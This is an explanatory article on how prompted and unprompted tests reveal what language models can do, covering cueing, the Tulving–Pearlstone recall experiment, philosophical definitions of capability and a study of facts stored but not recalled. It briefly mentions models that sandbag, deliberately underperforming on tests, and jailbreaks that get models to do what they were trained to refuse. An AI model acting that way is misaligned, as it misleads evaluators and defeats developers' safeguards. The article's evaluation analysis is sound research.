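# Prompted and Unprompted Recall as Evidence of What an AI System Can Do

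## What do prompted and unprompted mean in a test of an AI system?

Prompted and unprompted recall are two ways of testing what a person or a machine has in memory. The tester asks a question in both, but in a prompted test also gives help, such as a hint, an example or a list of possible answers. Psychologists have long used both on people. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence too, because large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) often fail a task when simply asked to do it but succeed when given help. Developers, safety researchers and regulators use these tests to judge what a system can do. The conclusions they can draw depend on what help they gave and how the model produces answers.

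### How a language model answers

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, up to trillions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software then picks one, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" A good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next word and, after "Charles" is added, gives "Darwin" a high probability.

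Because a model samples its answers, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A prompt, however long, does not change the model's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model picks up from examples in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A tester can therefore ask exactly the same model one question in ten different ways, which is impossible with a person, who would remember the earlier versions.

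Every output of a language model responds to some input, so no test of one is literally unprompted. Even when a user types only three words, the model usually receives more, because the developer puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the user doesn't see, before them. For Anthropic's Claude, that prompt runs to thousands of tokens. "Unprompted" can only mean that the test states the task and gives no other help. The same is true of free recall tests in memory research. *Specialized recall procedures*, an article on such tests, points out that when researchers ask people to recall a list freely, the list itself still serves as the cue.

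*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an experiment on prompting styles, describes the bare question as a measure of a model's "native" capability and compares it with a version that tells the model to think step by step. The word "native" is too strong, because developers now train many models to write out such steps by default. These models respond to a bare question with working that an older model produced only on request, so the same question can be a rather different test for two models.

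Writers on AI safety also use "unprompted" for things a system does without being asked. This use concerns propensity, meaning what a system tends to do, which a test of recall does not measure.

### The kinds of help

Testers can go beyond the bare question in many ways. The table shows the main ones, each applied to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", whose answer is George Eliot.

| Kind of help | What the tester adds |
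|---|---|
| None (bare question) | Nothing |
| Clearer instructions | "Give only the name on the title page." |
| Worked examples | Five other novels, each with its author |
| Thinking | Room to write out intermediate working before the answer |
| Tools and harness | A search engine, and software that runs the searches |
| Repeated attempts | Twenty tries, with credit if any one is right |
| Answer choices | George Eliot, Charlotte Brontë, Ernest Hemingway or Toni Morrison? |
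| Start of the answer | "George", which the model has to continue |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on several hundred other novels and their authors |

Clearer instructions can matter even here. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, and a model that answers "Mary Ann Evans" fails if the marking software accepts only the pen name. An instruction to give the pen name clarifies what the tester wants without giving the model any information about the book.

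Worked examples, or few-shot prompting, seem to act mostly in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin report that their main benefit is to show the task and the output format, and that examples with wrong answers can still raise a system's score. If examples worked by teaching facts, wrong ones should lower it. Examples can also give away answers. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of models' ability to analyse spectral data from condensed-matter physics, includes worked examples so that scores depend less on the tester's skill at prompting. In preliminary runs, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of working out their own. The researchers then made sure that no example shared its answer with the question under test, so that a model could not score by copying.

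When an AI system can use tools, a test measures more than the language model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent of this type as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and processes the answers. The score depends on both, and how much of it is due to the model varies between harnesses. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines harnesses that transfer capability from strong models to weaker ones. A minority of those built for the model GPT-5.4-mini contained deterministic solvers, ordinary programs that compute an answer by fixed rules. Where such a solver does the whole task, the language model may contribute almost nothing.

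Repeating a question gives the model no information about the answer, but it matters who chooses among the results. If a model names George Eliot once in twenty tries and a marker with the answer key picks out that response, the model has produced the right name, but the marker has identified it as right. A user without the key would have no way to tell which of the twenty answers to choose.

Published classifications mostly group these methods by how they work. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, groups the bare question, instructions and worked examples as direct prompting, and separates them from retrieval and tools and from prompts that a computer has tuned by training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that underperform on tests, divides the methods by whether they change the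 model's parameters, as fine-tuning does, or only the input, as worked examples and a supplied start to the response do.

Both schemes are useful to an engineer. For someone who wants to know what a success shows, they cut in the wrong place. The second scheme puts five unrelated novels and the word "George" on the same side of the line, although only the second of these gives away half the answer. Fine-tuning on other novels alters the parameters and yet may carry less information about *Middlemarch* than that one word does. (It has a difficulty of its own, since further training can teach a skill as well as bring one out.)

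### Help in using knowledge and help that supplies it

Whether the help gives information about the particular answer matters more. Four versions of the *Middlemarch* question show how the meaning of a correct reply depends on that information.

A model that answers "George Eliot" to the bare question has almost certainly drawn the name from its parameters, because nothing in the prompt points to it. If the question offers four choices, a model that has stored nothing about the book will still be right a quarter of the time. A model that has stored only that *Middlemarch* is a Victorian novel can rule out Hemingway and Morrison and be right half the time. A single correct choice is therefore weak evidence, and a tester needs to ask many questions and compare the score with the rate expected from guessing.

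The cue "George" works differently. Treat each name as one token. The probability that the model produces the full name is the probability of "George" after the question, multiplied by the probability of "Eliot" after the question and "George". Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.1 and 0.9. The model then answers the bare question correctly 9% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. When the tester supplies "George", only the second probability matters, so the success rate rises to 90%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. One interpretation is that the model had stored the author's name but rarely produced it from the question alone. Another is that "Eliot" is simply a likely surname after "George" in any discussion of Victorian novels, in which case the model would also answer "Eliot" when given the same cue for *New Grub Street*, which is by George Gissing. *On the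 Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this kind of first-token cueing to probe for failures of recall.

In the last version, the prompt contains the answer: "George Eliot published *Middlemarch* in 1871. Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" A correct reply shows that the model can find a name in a sentence, but not whether its parameters store the fact. People who ask a model about a long contract depend on this ability to read an answer from the prompt. A search engine turns the bare question into this version whenever it returns a page that names the author.

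### Free recall, cued recall and recognition

Psychology has standard names for three of these situations. In free recall, a person produces the information without outside help. Markowitsch (2013), in *Memory and Self*, gives the example of naming the British prime minister. In cued recall, the person gets a hint, such as the first letter of a name. In recognition, the person picks the right item from several, such as the correct photograph among similar ones. The bare question about *Middlemarch* corresponds to free recall, the hint "George" to cued recall, and the four choices to recognition.

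More prompting usually makes a test easier, but Tulving, in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, found an exception. Sixteen people learned 48 pairs of words until they could go through them twice without a mistake. They then failed to recognize about 10 per cent of the second words in a recognition test. Tulving's explanation was that the first word of a pair had been a better cue for the memory than the second word itself. Prompts can also reduce recall. People who are given part of a list as a reminder often recall less of the rest than people who are given nothing, an effect that *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes as very robust. A low score on a prompted test therefore doesn't prove that the score would have been even lower without the prompt.

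Human recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which people studied one list of words and tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half the words on all three attempts.

### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone, two psychologists at the University of Toronto, ran the classic experiment on what a cue reveals. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966), they asked whether a word that someone has just heard but cannot recall is gone from memory, or is still stored but cannot be retrieved. They called a memory available if it is in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

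They tested 948 high-school students and used the records of 929. Each student heard one of nine lists, which had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words to a category. A recording gave the name of each category and then the words that belonged to it, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember only the words. For the recall test, half of each class received booklets that listed the category names, and the other half received numbered blank lines. Both halves had been treated the same until then, so any difference in scores had to come from the test, not from what the students had stored.

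Students with the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them. When the students with blank lines tried again with the names, their scores rose significantly on every list but one.

Guessing from the cues probably explains little of the improvement in recall. A student who reads "weapons" could write "cannon" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much such guesses could have added. They used the list with the smallest significant gap between students with and without cues, which had 24 words in groups of four. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words on average. In earlier surveys of what people say when they hear a category name, the average word on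 this list had about a 5 per cent chance of coming up by free association. At that rate, guesses would have added about 0.16 of a correct word. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledged, but the actual difference was 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as much.

They also found that the printed names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but didn't help them recall more words from a category once they had recalled one. When students recalled at least one word from a category of two or four words, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average, with or without the printed names.

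For AI testing, the experiment is more useful as a design than as a theory of memory. It holds storage constant, varies only the help, and estimates how well someone who remembered nothing would do with that help. Holding storage constant is easier with a model, because its parameters stay fixed from one prompt to the next, but estimating the effect of help alone is harder, because no survey records what a model that had never encountered *Middlemarch* in training would write after "George".

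Researchers on language models have also adopted this vocabulary, though cautiously. *When Context Changes* (2026) uses the distinction between available and accessible information as a computational analogy, without claiming a shared biological mechanism. *Before the Word* (2026) compares naming failures in small models with the human tip-of-the-tongue state, but limits the comparison to a pattern of outcomes in which the model fails to produce a name but succeeds in a related selection task. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models pick out answers that they cannot generate, and suggests that a gap between storage and recall may be general to systems that store information under one set of conditions and recall it under another. The test design is useful whether or not this conjecture is true.

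### Two possible errors

A tester can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability. For example, the model answers the bare question with "Charlotte Brontë", and the tester reports that the model has no record of who wrote *Middlemarch*. Anyone who had seen only the Toronto students' booklets with blank lines would have made the same mistake and concluded that the students remembered only 16 words from the longest list. Linguists guard against this error by separating competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what the speaker does on an occasion.

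Testers can also make the opposite error and credit the model with a capability that the prompt supplied. For example, a tester writes "George", the model adds "Eliot", and the tester records that the model knew the name. The physics models that copied from their worked examples would have received credit in the same way, as would a model whose harness contained a program that solved the problem.

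Giving a model more help makes a tester less likely to miss a real capability, but if the help carries information about the answer, the score is also more likely to reflect the help. Clearer instructions, and examples that share no answers with the test, largely avoid this problem. Supplying the first word of the answer or a set of choices does not, so a success with either needs to be compared with how often the same help would produce the right answer from a model that had never stored it.

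## Does a capability count if it appears only under the right prompt?

Whether a tester has missed a capability, or credited a model with one it lacks, depends on what "capability" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out that AI researchers talk about capabilities constantly but rarely examine what it means for a model to have one. They compare several definitions using an invented character, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

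Anyone who tests Kevin has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. They also have to set the lighting, how long Kevin can look and whether he may touch the glaze, which Harding and Sharadin call the background conditions. For a language model, these include the prompting strategy, any procedure that turns a question into the text the model receives. One strategy might turn the numbers 23 and 34 into "What is 23 + 34?", and another might add a page of worked examples before the question. The definitions differ in how many background conditions a model has to succeed under, and in what else has to be true when it succeeds.

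### A single trial

On the simplest definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds on one question under one set of conditions, and lacks it if it fails. Harding and Sharadin call this definition naive and describe it only to show its flaws. In one of their examples, Kevin might identify a single forgery by luck. In another, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. If it had 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would answer "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" about once in 100,000 tries. Under this definition, a tester who saw only that correct answer would have to conclude that UNIFORM can add.

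Asking many questions takes care of luck. It doesn't help if Kevin fails on every vase because the room is dark.

### Competence and performance

In linguists' terms, Kevin's knowledge of vases is his competence, and the answers he gives in the dark are his performance. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and Firestone applied it in 2020 to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarizes Firestone's argument that performance may not reflect competence, because researchers give tasks to people and machines in different ways. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, report from the same work that a fair comparison therefore has to allow for the machine's particular constraints.

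In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence usually means a kind of knowledge, but their definition doesn't mention knowledge, so it avoids the objection that machines don't know anything. They argue that when a language model succeeds, researchers ask whether it really has the competence, but when it fails, they seldom ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused the failure.

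A test can hide a capability by demanding an additional skill. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question, and the models often did better by this measure. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that the explicit question also tests skill at judging grammar, which a speaker can lack while still using grammar correctly.

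The same problem can distort a comparison with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the task itself. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

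A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. It favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few repetitions and the right one, "glow sticks", after more. This is cleaner evidence of hidden competence than Lampinen's result because the tester added no text, whereas worked examples could in principle teach a model a pattern it lacked.

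Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorized earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them.

It isn't always clear which of a task's demands are extra. Webb and colleagues found that models could match average human performance on puzzles about analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that performance dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models did poorly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure doesn't count against a competence if it was caused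 by parts that don't contribute to the system's normal successes at the task.

Researchers have to decide how finely to define a capability before they can say which failures count against it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the specificity problem in *Deflating Deflationism*. They also discuss the well-known error in which models miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, not of thought. A prompt that spells the word out letter by letter would remove the obstacle if the capability in question is counting, but it would do part of the task for the model if the capability is counting the letters of a written word.

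### Success under at least one prompt

Competence under ideal conditions leads naturally to a more generous definition. A model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, because it resembles a standard philosophical account of the word "can", and they suggest that most people who work on AI use it in practice. (The next section takes up a similar choice for single facts, between asking whether a model gives the right answer in some context or under every phrasing.)

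The orthodox analysis gives the right result for Kevin, who succeeds once someone turns on the light. It also makes sense of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A model that produces hate speech only after a jailbreak already had the ability to produce it.

However, requiring only that some prompt exists is a very weak requirement. A prompting strategy can be any procedure, so a tester could write one that adds the two numbers with a calculator and tells the model to output the result. Every model that can copy a number would then reliably succeed and count as able to add. Harding and Sharadin call such background conditions gerrymandered.

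Less contrived successes can be just as misleading. Kevin might have seen all the test vases before and memorized their labels, or he might be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Language models have done similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that three simple rules could explain most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples for which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a public dataset of causes and effects that researchers use to test causal reasoning. In each case, the model reliably gives the right answers under some conditions, but not by using the capability the test is supposed to measure.

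### Success when the output is directed at the task

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and it succeeds when the output is correct. They don't claim that models have intentions.

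The main example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" has given the correct sum, but the reply is not evidence that it can add. In a variation, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to choose 57.

To find out whether an output is directed at a task, they propose changing the prompt in two ways. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as the numbers in an addition problem, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as the wording. The table shows the results the test would give if the model added the numbers, or if it followed one of the two instructions instead.

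| What the model is doing | Original reply | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the numbers | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Following "output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Picking a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

The model that follows "output 57" fails because its reply doesn't depend on the numbers. The tester can then check whether it is only following the instruction by changing "57" there to another number and seeing whether the reply changes to match. The random model fails because its reply changes when only the wording changes, although one rewording may not reveal this. If the model picks among the eleven numbers with equal probability, it will repeat 57 about 9 per cent of the time after one rewording, and less than one time in a thousand after each of three in a row.

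An output can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that always gave a sum one too high would answer 58 to the original question under any wording, and 59 after 23 is changed to 24. The best explanation is that it is adding incorrectly. If a model multiplied the numbers instead, its answers would also change with the numbers but not the wording, so the tester needs changes that distinguish the two operations. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product from 782 to 792.

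The test also detects the calculator prompt, as long as the tester changes only the question. If the tester reran the whole procedure with 24, the calculator would insert 58, the model would copy it, and the reply would seem to depend on the numbers in the question.

### From the definition to a test protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
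2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Put every question to the model under each set.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that aren't.
5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models under the conditions in which each does best, even if this means a different prompt for each. Liang and colleagues (2022) instead used the same prompting strategies for every model in HELM, a large comparison of language models, and regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do, and that the same prompt may hold back one model more than another.

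On this account, worked examples mostly make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, which fits the finding that even wrong examples can raise scores. Telling a model to think step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces attempts and leaves the underlying capability in place.

The fourth step can make a poor model look good. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 sums, discards 900 outputs and finds that 95 of the other 100 are right. The success rate among attempts is 95 per cent, but if all the discarded outputs were wrong, the accuracy across all 1,000 sums was only 9.5 per cent. Harding and Sharadin accept that the result is less reliable when few outputs remain, and suggest also reporting how often a model attempts the task. Readers need both figures to interpret a result.

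They admit other limits. A test of behaviour can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions, which might be true of real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no irrelevant change to make. It may also be unclear how much rewording would rule out a memorized answer. In such cases, they suggest also examining the model's internal processing.

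Requiring that wording make no difference can also be too strict. Small changes in a prompt often affect a language model's answers, even on tasks it is good at. A model that adds correctly but makes mistakes when a question is phrased unusually would fail the test, and the tester would discard a genuine attempt.

### Old objections to conditional definitions of ability

Philosophers have defined human abilities this way since at least 1910, when G. E. Moore proposed a version. In the simplest version, a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. J. L. Austin criticized such definitions in 1956, as did Keith Lehrer in 1968.

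An example in the style of Austin concerns a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap. A person who tried to break the vase would fail, but many people would say that she is still able to break it. The usual reply, which Harding and Sharadin adopt, is that "able" has two meanings here. She keeps her general ability to break the vase but lacks the specific ability to break it while it is wrapped.

Lehrer's objection is harder to answer. Sometimes a person would succeed if she tried, but is unable to try. Someone might be so afraid of blood that she can't begin to bandage a wound, although she would succeed if she tried. The simple definition implies that she is able to bandage it, which seems wrong. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case for AI, in which safety training works so well that no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech. They accept that the training would then seem to have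 removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried.

They point to a possible repair by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), who say that a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and trying that action would typically result in her doing the thing. This also covers people who can do something only when they aren't trying to. A nervous dancer may flail whenever she tries to dance, but dance well when she tries only to keep time with the music. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model would therefore lack the ability to produce hate speech, because none of its likely outputs would lead to it.

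The repair gives the right answer for this case, but what a model is likely to produce depends on the prompt. A tester therefore still faces the original problem of deciding which prompts to consider when saying which actions are available.

### Success by non-human means

Some people accept that a model gives the right answers but deny that it has the capability because it doesn't work as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and treat it as a form of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards to judge a machine. (The other form is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence.) They give the example of a model that has learned a general method for addition that differs from the human one. They argue that the model can add if its method works for new sums. A model that had only memorized a table of sums wouldn't have this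 capability, because it would have no answer for a sum outside the table.

Memorization is harder to judge when it covers every case. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model could store the sum of each one. Millière and Rathkopf's emphasis on general and flexible methods suggests that such a model still can't add. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, allow that Kevin would be able to detect forgeries if he had memorized every Ming vase, since there would be no vase he'd get wrong. The disagreement mostly disappears if we say specifically that the model can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers but can't add numbers in general.

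One objection is that human thought has to be the standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research should start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. A model may add numbers differently from the way people do, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

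Human standards can also be unfair if they rest on an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the habit of judging other minds by such standards, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. Linguists excuse people's grammatical slips as errors of performance, but may expect a model to be almost perfect before they credit it with grammar. To be consistent, researchers can either excuse comparable errors in both people and models or, if human competence is closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, count the errors against both.

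### Where the model ends and the harness begins

A capability claim must also specify what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that scores each possible next token. They count the software that splits text into tokens, the method of picking the next token, the system prompt and any tools as background conditions. On this view, the trouble with "strawberry" comes at least partly from the conditions of the test. They cite work in which changing how the input was split into tokens significantly improved models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

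They regard the boundary between a model and its background conditions as largely a matter of convention. They suggest treating a piece of the surrounding software as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in all their tests of that model, and as part of the background conditions if evaluators vary it. When the software becomes very complex, for example by chaining together many calls to a language model, they suggest treating the combination as a new model.

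The rule works well for a product that always comes with the same harness, but less well when people can obtain the language model separately, because the boundary then depends on testers' habits. If every tester used a harness with a built-in solver, like some of those built for GPT-5.4-mini, the rule would make the solver part of the model, and the model would count as able to do whatever the solver does. The same parameters would lack that ability when run without the harness.

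Van Duijn and colleagues compare a harness to a notebook. Some philosophers argue that a notebook someone reliably consults plays the same role as memory and should count as part of that person's thinking. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore allow that a whole system can have a capacity that the language model alone lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The whole system can play Hanabi, but saying without qualification that the language model can would be misleading.

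Stating exactly what the evaluators tested can prevent most of the confusion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's terms for this purpose. In its framework, a description of an evaluation identifies the system by name, version and, where possible, architecture and parameters, and separately lists the test conditions, such as settings, tools and limits on computation.

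### General ability and ability in one deployment

A model can have a capability in general and lack it in a particular product. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model can still produce such outputs, just as a wrapped vase is still fragile, but the product can't deliver them. If someone copied the model's parameters and ran them without the filter, the ability would be available again.

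The reverse is possible too. If Kevin had seen every vase that would ever come up for sale, an auctioneer could safely employ him to detect forgeries, even though he couldn't judge a new vase. A model that has memorized the answers to every question its users will ask has a similar ability, but only in that deployment.

To measure what a model can do in a particular deployment, evaluators have to test it on questions like those it will receive there. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a test with many such reviews is more informative than a general one. Evaluators should also vary only what can vary in use. Users of a website chatbot can change the prompt but not the other settings. Some customer service systems offer only a fixed menu of questions, so users can't change the prompt either. If a capability appears only under a special prompt, those users can't use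 it, even if the model has it.

General ability is harder to settle because it is unclear how wide a range of conditions the model has to handle. Harding and Sharadin require only one set of conditions in which the model's attempts reliably succeed. Meertens and colleagues, who study how aware artificial systems are of their surroundings, build on this account but require success across varied conditions and versions of the task. For example, a robot that can find its way should be able to do so in different lighting and around different obstacles.

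A model that adds correctly under only one carefully tuned prompt would have the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition, provided the prompt doesn't supply the answers, but would probably lack it on the stricter definition. Harding and Sharadin's definition suits a tester who wants to know whether a model could do something harmful, because people who want the harmful result will search for a prompt that works. They note that for an ability such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be a cause for concern. The stricter definition is safer for someone who wants to rely on the model's sums, since ordinary users won't know which prompt to use.

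## How can a test tell a fact that is stored but not recalled from one that was never learned?

A wrong answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" can mean that the model never stored the fact or only that it failed to recall it. More training data could supply a missing fact, but won't necessarily help a model recall one that is already in its parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model produces it in at least one favourable context, and as recalled only if the model correctly answers every version of a question about it.

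### The criteria for encoding and knowledge

The facts come from Wikipedia, which was probably in the training data of every model tested. Each fact links two things named in an article. A direct question asks for the one named later, and a reverse question asks for the one named first. Suppose an invented article contains the sentence "*The Ferrymen of Ostrel* is the only novel by the botanist Agnes Rowe." The direct question is "Who wrote *The Ferrymen of Ostrel*?" and the reverse question is "Which novel did Agnes Rowe write?"

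The model answers each question q eight times, and another model grades the responses. The grade g(q) is the proportion of correct responses among those that are clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Responses that are only partly right, or that the grader can't assess, don't count. A model has encoded a fact f if

∃ q ∈ E_f : g(q) > 0.5

In words, on at least one task in the set E_f, more than half of the graded responses are correct. The set contains two tasks. In one, the model receives the article's text up to just before the answer and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same text with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence.

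A model knows the fact if

∀ q ∈ Q_f : g(q) > 0.5

This means more than half of the graded responses are correct for every question in the set Q_f. The set has four questions because it includes a direct and a reverse question, each asked once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday wording. None of the four comes with the article's text.

The table shows made-up results for the fact about Agnes Rowe.

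| Task or question | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade without thinking | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | Not tested |
| Question after the article's text | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | Not tested |
| Direct, article's wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Reverse, article's wording | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
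| Reverse, everyday wording | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The model has encoded the fact, because it passes one of the two encoding tasks. Without thinking, it doesn't know the fact, because it fails both reverse questions (a grade of exactly 0.5 isn't enough to pass). With thinking, it passes all four questions and so knows the fact.

Calderon and colleagues never allow thinking in the encoding tasks, because a model that can think might work out an answer it hasn't stored. A model might still guess the answer from the article's text, which is a strong cue. They tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that the text gives away, such as "South Africa" at the end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, passed the encoding test for only 14 per cent of the facts, which suggests that most of the remaining answers were hard to guess. This is only a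 rough check, because a larger model may be better at guessing.

### Five profiles

Each fact gets one of five profiles, depending on whether the model has encoded it and whether the model knows it with or without thinking. The table also shows how common each profile was in three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
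|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

The invented fact about Agnes Rowe has the profile "recall with thinking". If one reverse question had stayed at 0.5 with thinking, the profile would have been "recall failure", even though the model named Rowe every time it was asked the direct questions. A "recall failure" profile therefore doesn't mean the model can never produce the fact.

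"Inference without encoding" covers facts that a model may have worked out or guessed, but also stored facts that the encoding tasks failed to detect. A model could in theory also know a fact without thinking yet fail both encoding tasks. This happened for fewer than 0.5 per cent of facts in every model, and Calderon and colleagues exclude these cases as noise.

### How much the models had stored

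The full test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts and ten questions for each: two for encoding, four for knowledge, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used web searches to reject any with more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues then checked by hand the 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 Google and OpenAI models. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the responses, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

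The strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98 per cent of the facts. But they couldn't directly recall 26–34 per cent of the facts despite having encoded them, and they still couldn't recall 11–12 per cent with thinking. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on both counts. It had encoded 92 per cent and couldn't recall 18 per cent even with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70 per cent of its errors.

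Larger models store more facts, but don't necessarily recall a larger share of what they store. From the smallest Gemma3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. The largest model could complete many of the newly stored facts when they appeared in an article, but couldn't reliably produce them when asked.

The high encoding rates apply to facts from Wikipedia, most of them fairly prominent, so they don't show that a model has stored 95 per cent of what is in technical manuals or local newspapers. The strict definition of knowledge also makes the recall problem look larger than it would in an ordinary quiz. When the larger models didn't know a fact without thinking, they had failed in both directions only 15–30 per cent of the time. In the other cases they could answer either the direct or the reverse questions.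 Someone who only asks who wrote *The Ferrymen of Ostrel* wouldn't notice that the model can't name the novel when asked about Agnes Rowe.

### Rare facts

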